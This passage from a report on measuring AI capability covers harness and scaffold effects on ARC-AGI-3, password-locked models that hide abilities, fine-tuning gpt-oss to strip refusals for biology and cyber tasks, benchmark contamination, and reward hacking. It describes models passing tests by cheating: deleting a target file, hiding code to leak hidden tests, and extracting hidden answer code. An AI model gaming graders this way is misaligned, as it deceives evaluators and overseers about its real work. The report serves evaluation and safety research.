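ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, who can solve all the games.

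In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, which is called compaction. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

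Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize also published the results for each setting, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
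| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. With the Standard harness, the highest setting scored 45 points more than the low one, perhaps because more reasoning on each turn partly made up for what the model had lost from earlier turns. An evaluator who tested only the Standard harness might have concluded that these games require a lot of reasoning, when much of that reasoning may have gone into repeating work the model had already done. Besides scoring higher, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in the games that both harnesses solved at the same setting.

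OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem two months earlier. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, and it looked for better settings after seeing a low one. But ARC Prize later found a larger gap for GPT-6 Astra on games that it had not made public.

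Whether the gap is elicitation error depends on what the second harness adds. The Provider Adapter gives the model no information about the games. It preserves what the model has already worked out, which would help on many other long tasks. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex, and anyone with access to its API can use them. The adapter is therefore fair elicitation rather than outside help under the standard set out at the start of this report. For a user or attacker with API access, a score from the Standard harness has an elicitation error of at least 36 points at every setting.

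ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. It wants to compare models under identical conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% is a reasonable measure of how it performs under those conditions, but not of what it can do. Mixing the two kinds of measurement leads to bad comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

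A third harness, PRO-LONG, is closer to the boundary between the model's own ability and outside help. It let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote map readers, search programs and, for one game, a maze solver. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such tools. That distinction matters less to an evaluator worried about misuse, since an attacker can easily give a model somewhere to run code. But a maze solver written by the evaluator would have been outside help.

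This large error on an unfamiliar task supports the closeness claim, but the harness was also unfamiliar. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained. A harness that deletes this reasoning is far from that training whatever the task, and it might also hurt a model on a long coding job. In the right harness, GPT-6 Astra had almost no room left for elicitation error on the games. The games may also have become more familiar, since ARC Prize offers 25 of them to the public and a developer could train on similar ones.

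### Models that hide a known ability

Real scaffolds can show that a score was too low, but not how much ability is still hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* avoids this problem by building models with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained each model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker one when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model without the password. Because they could measure its performance with the password, they knew roughly what score a perfect elicitation method should reach.

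The tests covered programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When the model had to write out a full answer, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. So few examples could hardly have taught the model to program, and must mainly have brought out skills it had already learned. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the right answer carries so little information.

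The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, many of the locked models stayed well short of their full ability, no matter how many examples the researchers used. This is a problem for evaluators whose models may be better at a task than the people or older models available to demonstrate it.

RL needs no demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tested one method that collected 640 attempts in each round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely produced a good solution to reinforce. RL failed completely when the locked model imitated random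 text.

These results suggest that fine-tuning will be least reliable on the tasks where evaluators most need it. Bug fixing has plenty of good examples, and the model often succeeds at it without help. An unusual task may have few good examples, and the model may rarely succeed at it unaided, so a failed attempt to raise the score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The choice of training tasks also matters. Fine-tuning on one type of mathematics problem unlocked the others, and fine-tuning on programming could unlock mathematics even when the two had different passwords. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones. If something similar happens in ordinary models, an evaluator can't safely assume that fine-tuning only on harmless tasks, where the model already shows its full ability, will also reveal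 hidden abilities on dangerous ones.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. It tests them on password-locked models and on models made harder to unlock by circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The study recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

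The same subject can therefore seem well or badly elicited depending on how the ability is hidden. For the harder kind of model, prompting failed on programming, even though programming is close to most developers' training, but worked on multiple-choice questions. This pattern results from how the researchers built the models, so it is weak evidence of where elicitation error naturally occurs.

Both studies also hid abilities more neatly than ordinary training is likely to. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* warns that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent inside the model, and that a real model may never happen to use them during RL. In a smaller experiment, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. The small number of examples needed to unlock these models is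 probably a best case.

### Retraining gpt-oss for dangerous tasks

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured elicitation on dangerous tasks directly. OpenAI, where they worked, was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone retrain it. They used OpenAI's own RL methods to simulate an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In the definition's terms, they set e very high.

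They first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. Separately, they trained versions for biology and cybersecurity. This order of work is useful to copy, because it splits the total gain in two:

E = [S(no refusals) − S(released)] + [S(specialist) − S(no refusals)]

The first bracket is ability that the model's safety training suppressed. The second is ability that specialist training adds, and it may include some new skill.

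In biology, the team gave the model a web browser and trained it on a mix of public, internal and synthetic data. The largest effect they describe was on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The elicitation error for this attacker was therefore more than 20 percentage points. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. Specialist knowledge seems to have contributed less.

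The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from school, university and uncategorised competitions. The team used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final score. METR and AISI recommend this separation of development and test tasks. Because the model had a browser, the team also blocked websites that contained solutions.

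After this work, the score on professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful runs, and a scaffold that generated several actions and let the model choose between them. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges at least once. An attacker might manage that many attempts in private, but not while hiding on a live network.

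The team then tested gpt-oss on five simulated networks, where it had to complete an attack in a sequence of steps. Without hints, it scored 0% before and after the training. OpenAI's stronger model at the time, o3, also scored 0%.

If distance from training were the main cause of elicitation error, we might have expected a bigger gain on the cyber tests than on ordinary software. Wallace and colleagues think there was little to gain because gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests and had already been trained extensively as an agent. On this view, much of an attack resembles other computer work, and the developer had already elicited what the model could do, so the model's limited ability kept it from doing better.

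That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The common failures included wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, ignoring hints and giving up on promising approaches. METR considers several failures like these easy to fix with better scaffolding, and Wallace and colleagues admit they used simple scaffolds. They cite earlier work in which an agent that delegated tasks to other agents did better. They also trained on short challenges rather than the long network attacks, so the skills may not have carried over. The zero scores show that this effort didn't help, but a different one might have.

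OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. Independent replication would be valuable because OpenAI wanted to release the model. Still, testing a model retrained by the developer's own staff, with its best training methods and a large budget, gives much stronger evidence for ruling out a risk than testing only the released model, which would have scored zero on the written biology questions.

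### Do the gaps grow with distance?

The largest gap came from an unfamiliar task, ARC-AGI-3, but some of the smallest gains also came from unfamiliar tasks. Scaffolds made a sizeable difference to bug fixing, while expensive fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss at attacking computers. These results are hard to compare because some experiments changed the scaffold and others fine-tuned the model, and each method may fix problems the other can't.

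The nearest thing to a treatment shared across benchmarks is OpenAI's Responses API, which OpenAI recommends and which can retain a model's reasoning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported an improvement of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using it. On ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction together added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The closeness claim predicts this pattern, but the models differed, and losing reasoning may have lowered scores more on ARC-AGI-3's games because they depend on memory, not because they were further from training. A model that forgets why it changed some code can open the file again, while a player who forgets the rules of a game has to rediscover them. MiniMax, another developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own API implementation and the standard one on tau-bench, even though that benchmark has the model deal with a simulated user, and talking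 to users is a common task for language models.

The measured elicitation error also depends on how difficult the tasks are. Suppose that a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four on every task. A model that succeeded 50% of the time now succeeds 80% of the time, a gain of 30 points. On easy tasks where it already scored 95%, it gains less than 4 points, and on very hard ones where it scored 1%, it gains about 3. The elicitation error therefore looks eight to ten times as large on the tasks of middling difficulty, even though the scaffold improved the odds equally on all of them. This may be why gpt-oss, which scored zero on the simulated networks, showed no gain there.

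Comparing odds removes some of this distortion. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% multiplies the odds by about four, while a 15-point rise within the range of scores Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified roughly doubles them. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success, but it suggests that the starting scores don't fully explain the larger gap on the games.

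None of these experiments varied distance from training while holding difficulty fixed. An evaluator could do so by choosing two sets of tasks, such as Python bugs and decisions in a simulated shop, on which the same model succeeds half the time in a plain scaffold. The evaluator would then make the same changes for both sets, starting with better memory, and compare the gains. After choosing the tasks, the evaluator should measure the starting scores again in fresh runs, because some tasks would have been chosen only because the model was unlucky on its first attempt, and their scores would rise on the second even if the scaffold stayed the same.

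## Checking failed and passed runs for errors in both directions

An evaluator who reads the transcripts of finished runs may find that the model failed for a trivial reason, or that it passed without doing the work. Reviewing failed runs mostly raises a score and reviewing passed runs mostly lowers it, so an evaluator who reviews only one kind will bias the result.

### Sorting the failures

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR calls a failure spurious if a bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little training would remove it, and if the same fix would work on almost any other task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but it might cause trouble on other tasks.

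| Type of failure | Example | What to do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer without checking it, with plenty of its token budget left | Correct it |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it, after trying to fix failures like it on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it, or try to fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

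The evaluator can correct a spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, by patching the mistake and letting the agent continue from there, or by counting the run as a success. The evaluator can stop working on the development tasks after fixing all the spurious failures and dealing with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after dealing with the five most important ones.

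Most of the assistant habits described earlier, such as waiting for approval, count as spurious failures. For less obvious cases, METR suggests that a spurious mistake should be one that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct, and that it should recur in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how many tokens a plan will take, the failure is spurious, because one line in the prompt could correct for it. If its estimates err in both directions, no such line would help, and METR counts the failure as real.

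Missing knowledge is treated similarly. A failure is spurious if the model didn't know today's date, because the evaluator can add the date to every prompt, but real if the model lacked a hint that matters for only one task. METR also treats a browsing tool that garbles one website as a tradeoff, although it looks like a bug, because special code for that site would tailor the scaffold to the test.

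Which failures count as spurious and which as real changes as tools improve. One of METR's examples of a real failure is an agent that can't fit everything it needs for a long task into its context window. But GPT-6 Astra gained at least 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when a different harness preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. METR acknowledges that a real failure may come from scaffolding that isn't sophisticated enough, when better tools would take a lot of work to build. So the failures an evaluator leaves uncorrected can still include elicitation error, especially on long tasks.

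When METR published this system, it had not used it for a full evaluation, or confirmed by experiment that the three types are natural groups that respond to fixes as it expected. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR warns that a score can be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, and too low if they miss spurious ones. Some weaknesses may never show up as a specific failure that anyone could correct, such as when a model takes a mediocre approach from start to finish.

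METR wants a written explanation of every failed run in the final test, so that an outsider can check how the failures were sorted by comparing the explanations with the transcripts. It also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the evaluator knows. If the final score is the same with and without the password, the corrections have recovered the ability that the lock hid.

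### Estimating a corrected score

Once the evaluator has sorted the failures, a simple formula gives a corrected score:

S′ = S + f × q × (100 − S)

Here S is the measured score in per cent, f is the share of failures that reviewers judged spurious, and q is the chance that such a run would have passed after the fix. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 tasks and reviewers judge 30% of its 80 failures spurious. If all the repaired runs would have passed, q is 1 and the corrected score is 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44%. If only half would have passed, q is 0.5 and the corrected score is 32%. An evaluator trying to rule out a score of 40% would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on q.

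Counting a spurious failure as a success assumes that q is 1. This is reasonable for short tasks but not for long ones, because the agent would still have had to finish the job. The agent in the earlier example made an uncaught mistake on 0.1% of its steps. If a spurious failure stops it at step 2 of a 20-step bug fix, it would have completed the other 18 steps without an uncaught mistake 98% of the time. If the failure comes at step 200 of 2,000 in the shop, the chance is only about 17%. On long tasks the evaluator should therefore let the agent continue if the budget allows. If it doesn't, setting q to 1 is still conservative for a rule-out claim, as long as the sorting is right.

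A high rate of fixable failures makes it hard to set an upper bound. If q is unknown, the corrected score could lie anywhere from S to S + f × (100 − S). For a model that scores 30%, that range is 7 points wide if 10% of the failures look fixable and 42 points wide if 60% do.

METR had this problem with o1-preview in 2024. On tasks that tested autonomy and AI research, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini scored no higher than the best public model METR had evaluated. But METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities, because a little work on the agent had already raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

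In a later report, METR measured how much spurious failures changed a result. In November 2025, it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or required abilities that the agent's setup didn't provide. METR removed seven of these tasks instead of counting them as passes, so it did not have to guess q. The estimate rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, which is well within the original 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

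GPT-5's time horizon rose by about the same proportion without those tasks. Broken tasks may therefore have little effect on comparisons between two similar models, but they matter more for claims about what one model can do. They also limit how high a test can measure. METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best real agent on each task would have a time horizon of about 10 hours on the full set, and more than 15 hours without the seven suspect tasks.

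METR calls this check "a highly biased procedure" because it covered only failed runs. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader has wrongly failed five runs and wrongly passed five others. The errors cancel, so the 60% score is correct. A reviewer who reads only the failures will find the five wrongly failed runs and report 65%.

### Patterns that deserve a second look

Evaluators can spot some problems in the scores before they open a transcript. Under METR's guidelines, an agent should pass nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, with a smooth decline in between. If it often fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If it sometimes passes very hard ones, a lucky guess may be enough to pass. Scores that vary widely across repeated runs of one task can also signal a problem. In METR's example, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which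 could mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that something keeps crashing or that the elicitation is poor.

Low scores on easy tasks are an especially useful sign of a setup error when the work is unusual, because the evaluator has few earlier results to compare with. Someone testing a model on the simulated shop could add a task of ordering only one product from a named supplier. If the model often failed that task, the evaluator should suspect the setup before judging the model's business sense. However, some tasks that are easy for people are hard for a model even with good elicitation, and short jobs on a visual interface may be among them.

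Some of METR's warning signs concern the evaluators. One is a much higher score on the development tasks than on the final ones. Another is a score that drops significantly after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, which METR regards as evidence of gaming. METR is thinking of a developer who wants a dangerous ability to look weak. A developer advertising a coding model wants it to look strong, so a reviewer of those results should be equally suspicious of exclusions that raise the score.

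### Problems the model has already seen

Closeness to training can make a score too high on passed runs. The most extreme case is contamination, where the training data contain the test's own problems or solutions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking challenge in which a model had to extract hidden text from a file. The model wrote both a command and its output before the computer had run anything. The output was correct, and the model passed by submitting the answer it contained.

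SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug fixes used in several experiments described earlier, is a good place to look for contamination. METR expects the benchmark's problems to be quite similar to tasks on which OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly. The problems also come from 12 popular open-source projects, whose code and release notes are public. A model is supposed to see only the description of a bug and the code before the repair, and its solution has to pass hidden tests.

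In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Some tests reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low, and models have seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which makes scores too high.

To check the tests, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

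- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One test called a new function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages imply that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a model could have been close to the maximum while appearing to fail almost a fifth of the problems. The true maximum may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may sometimes guess what a test requires.

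When a faulty test rejects a correct solution, the error is not strictly elicitation error. A better prompt or scaffold can't make the test accept the solution, so both S and C(e) are too low. METR still classes incorrect scoring as a spurious failure, which makes sense for a reviewer who wants to know what the model can do. An evaluator who reports elicitation error should separate it from grading error, or a broken grader will look like evidence that familiar tasks are badly elicited.

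The first evidence of exposure was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting and added it because it expected hidden tests to check for it. This fits METR's warning about success on very hard tasks. Evaluators can use tests that no honest solution should pass to help detect contamination.

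OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem, with 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

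That is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. A model that recalls a solution after 15 turns of questioning may not use it when asked to fix the bug. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't estimate by how many points. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible problems from memory, that added 6.2 points to its score. Exposure could also have helped on the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit, since o3 solved those consistently and nobody checked whether it had remembered them.

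Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The scaffold comparisons in the previous section are probably less affected than the scores, because each one ran the same model, with the same solutions memorized, on the same test. They may still understate the scaffold's importance, because a model that has memorized a solution can succeed with poor tools.

METR's guidelines recommend leaving out tasks that a model has memorised and adjusting the weights of the rest, but only when there is specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, or perfect code written on the first try where people would normally need to debug. An unusually high score is not enough. If it were, a developer who wanted a model to look less capable could dismiss its best results as memorised.

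### Passing without doing the task

A model can also pass by exploiting the grader, which is called reward hacking. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which the model had to produce the same output as a certain file. The model deleted the file and produced nothing, and the grader gave it a nearly perfect score.

RL on tasks that a program can check may encourage models to exploit loopholes, because training reinforces a loophole that passes just as it would reinforce good work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take such shortcuts. The rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. On familiar, automatically checked tasks, evaluators should therefore worry less about hidden ability and more about false passes. This is a reasonable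 inference from how RL works, but the rates aren't broken down by how close the tasks are to training.

METR checks for reward hacking after each set of runs. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, and several people review them before METR changes any scores. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR confirmed 14 of those as reward hacks. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models. If it did equally well here, it probably missed no more than one or two.

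Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but marking them as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. If METR had counted them as successes and removed the seven broken tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes. Decisions about a small share of the runs and tasks could therefore almost double the estimate, although METR would still have concluded that the model posed a low risk.

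Seven months later, the choice mattered far more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model in its ReAct scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

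| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | More than 270 | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. This evidence is weaker than a good test would provide, because cheating may have affected the other benchmarks too.

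None of the three treatments measures how often the model could have solved the tasks honestly. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 runs honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats on 20. Its score is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out and 60% if they count as successes. If it had attempted those 20 runs honestly, it might have failed or passed them all, so its honest score could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The 50% figure is accurate only if the model would have done as well on those runs as on the others, which is unlikely if it mostly cheats when a task is hard. Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

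Marking cheating as failure can therefore create elicitation error, because the model may have been able to do the work but taken a shortcut because one was available. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. An evaluator can also state the rules more clearly, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be effective. If neither is possible, the evaluator should report two scores, one counting cheating runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. This problem doesn't affect a rule-out claim only if the claim still holds when every cheating run counts as a success.

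METR's 2024 guidelines are stricter about correcting passes than about correcting failures, because evaluators could lower a score by calling successes spurious. The guidelines recommend changing and repeating a task only if it has a clear bug or people now find it significantly easier than they did originally. This rule fits GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fairly well, because a test that exposes its answers differs from the one its designers meant to build.

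### New tasks or familiar ones

Evaluators can avoid contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private. But if a new task also has unfamiliar tools, a longer run or an unusual subject, elicitation error may make the score too low. On a well-known public benchmark, the score may be too high because the model has memorized some of the answers.

Evaluators can often avoid both problems by using new tasks of a kind the model was trained on, because contamination depends on whether the model has seen the specific tasks. For example, they could plant new bugs in a private code repository and give the model its usual command line, file editor and tests. All five features on the closeness checklist would stay the same, but the model could not have seen the answers. MirrorCode takes a similar approach to longer tasks with its three private programs.

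Changing old problems takes less work than writing new ones, but the new version must differ enough from the original. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it does if recognising the original would be harder than solving the new problem, though they admit this is difficult to establish in practice. They also suggest randomising details to find out whether the model has learned a general method, but warn that models are getting better at recognising problems despite such changes. Their advice comes from experience of building cybersecurity tests, and they say experiments to validate it would be valuable.

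An evaluator can use both old and new tasks to estimate the size of each problem. Suppose that three sets of tasks take people about equally long, and a model gets these scores:

| Set of tasks | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Published problems in a familiar format | 80 |
| New problems in the same format | 68 |
| New problems in an unfamiliar format | 35 |

The 12-point drop between the first two rows is a rough estimate of how much exposure helped. The further 33-point drop comes from the format and could be missing skill or elicitation error. The evaluator can work on the scaffold for the unfamiliar set and see how much of the 33 points this recovers. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so a difference of a few points would mean little.

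Another option is to improve the scaffold or fine-tune the model on extra tasks in the unfamiliar format, while keeping the final problems private. This makes the format more familiar without revealing any answers, but the extra tasks require a lot of resources when each takes days.

Some tasks would no longer test the right ability if an evaluator made them familiar to the model. For example, fixing bugs in a private repository can't show whether an agent could keep itself running for weeks while a government tries to stop it. Gekker and colleagues recommend combining tests of narrow skills with tests of whole operations, and awarding credit at several points along the way. For an unusual task, the narrow tests can use familiar formats. If a model passes all of them but fails the whole operation, it may be unable to combine the skills, or the scaffold may be failing over a long run. If the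 model fails a necessary skill in a format it knows well, there is much stronger support for ruling out the capability.

Internet access creates a similar conflict. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with a connection may look up a known software vulnerability, so the test won't show whether it can discover a new one. Without a connection, the test is unlike a real attack. Blocking only the websites that contain solutions, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, is a sensible compromise if the evaluator can find all of those sites.

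Private, human-graded tasks avoid some loopholes in automatic tests, but may be much further from a lab's training. OpenAI has experts write and grade the tasks in GDPVal, one of its own benchmarks, and says this takes a lot of resources. METR moved in a similar direction in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

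A model is unlikely to have relied on memorised answers for that task, and it had no test suite to exploit. But such designs are hard to check automatically, so developers have probably done little of the elicitation themselves. The models may lack the judgement to design a good evaluation, or they may not have known what METR's researchers would find useful. METR could test this by showing the models several good and bad designs with the researchers' comments, then asking for designs on a different subject.

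## Setting and stating confidence in a score

Checking can't remove every source of elicitation error, so a rule-out claim needs an upper bound that allows for both the remaining elicitation error and sampling error. The allowance for elicitation error should usually be bigger for an unusual task.

### One score, two upper bounds

Suppose that a model scores 40% on 400 tasks, and that the evaluator would consider it dangerous at 50%. The standard error (SE) of the score is

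√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0245

or 2.45 points. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If there were no elicitation error, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 40 + 1.645 × 2.45, or about 44%.

To include elicitation error, the evaluator needs an expected shortfall, m, and a standard deviation, s, which describes how uncertain m is. If the shortfall and the sampling error are independent, their variances add, and the upper bound is

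U = S + m + 1.645 × √(SE² + s²)

The table below works this out for two shortfalls from the token-budget experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, treating each ± as a standard deviation. The smaller shortfall is the average gain on TerminalBench, and the larger is the gain on FrontierMath, rounded.

| | Small shortfall | Large shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall (points) | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 12 ± 11 |
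| Best estimate of ability (%) | 41.3 | 52 |
| Combined standard deviation (points) | √(6.0 + 1.0) = 2.65 | √(6.0 + 121) = 11.3 |
| 95% upper bound (%) | 41.3 + 4.4 ≈ 46 | 52 + 18.5 ≈ 70 |
| Chance that ability exceeds 50% | Under 0.1% | 57% |

At the same measured score, the evaluator can rule out the dangerous level if the shortfall is small, but the model is more likely than not to be above that level if the shortfall is large. To rule out 50%, the evaluator would need a score of 44% or less with the small shortfall and 19% or less with the large one.

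In the second case, even increasing the number of tasks to 40,000 would lower the upper bound by less than half a point, because uncertainty about elicitation makes up 95% of the variance. Better elicitation could lower it much more. If it raised the score by only one point and gave the evaluator good reason to think the remaining shortfall was 2 ± 2 points, the bound would drop to 48%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

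The normal approximation fits the large shortfall badly. It implies a 14% chance of a shortfall below zero, which is impossible for these gains. The real gains were probably skewed, and the skew matters most at the high end of the distribution, which an upper bound depends on.

The averages and standard deviations also come from only six models. A t-distribution, which allows for small samples, raises the bound for the large shortfall from about 70% to about 76%. The bound for the small shortfall stays under 47%. This calculation still treats the six models as independent, although they came from only two companies.

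The standard error also assumes the 400 tasks are independent. If they came in 40 groups of ten similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error would nearly double to 4.7 points. The bound for the small shortfall would then be 49%, just under the threshold.

The borrowed gains reflect only the effect of extra tokens in one simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound. Scores on TerminalBench and on AISI's cyber tasks kept rising with the token budget, so a gain measured at any cap may be smaller than the gain from a larger budget.

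If a better scaffold might add another 5 ± 5 points, which is an invented figure, the bound for the small shortfall becomes

40 + 1.3 + 5 + 1.645 × √(6.0 + 1.0 + 25) ≈ 56%

The evaluator could no longer rule out 50%, even on a familiar task. The 46% bound is therefore justified only if the evaluator has also checked the scaffold or limits the claim to people who use the same one.

FrontierMath is also a poor stand-in for an unusual task, since labs have trained on mathematics for years. Its gain illustrates how a large and uncertain shortfall affects an upper bound, but it can't be used to estimate the shortfall on a simulated shop. A closeness rating of "far" is a reason to choose a larger s, but the evaluator still has to estimate its value.

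### Using trained tasks as a ceiling

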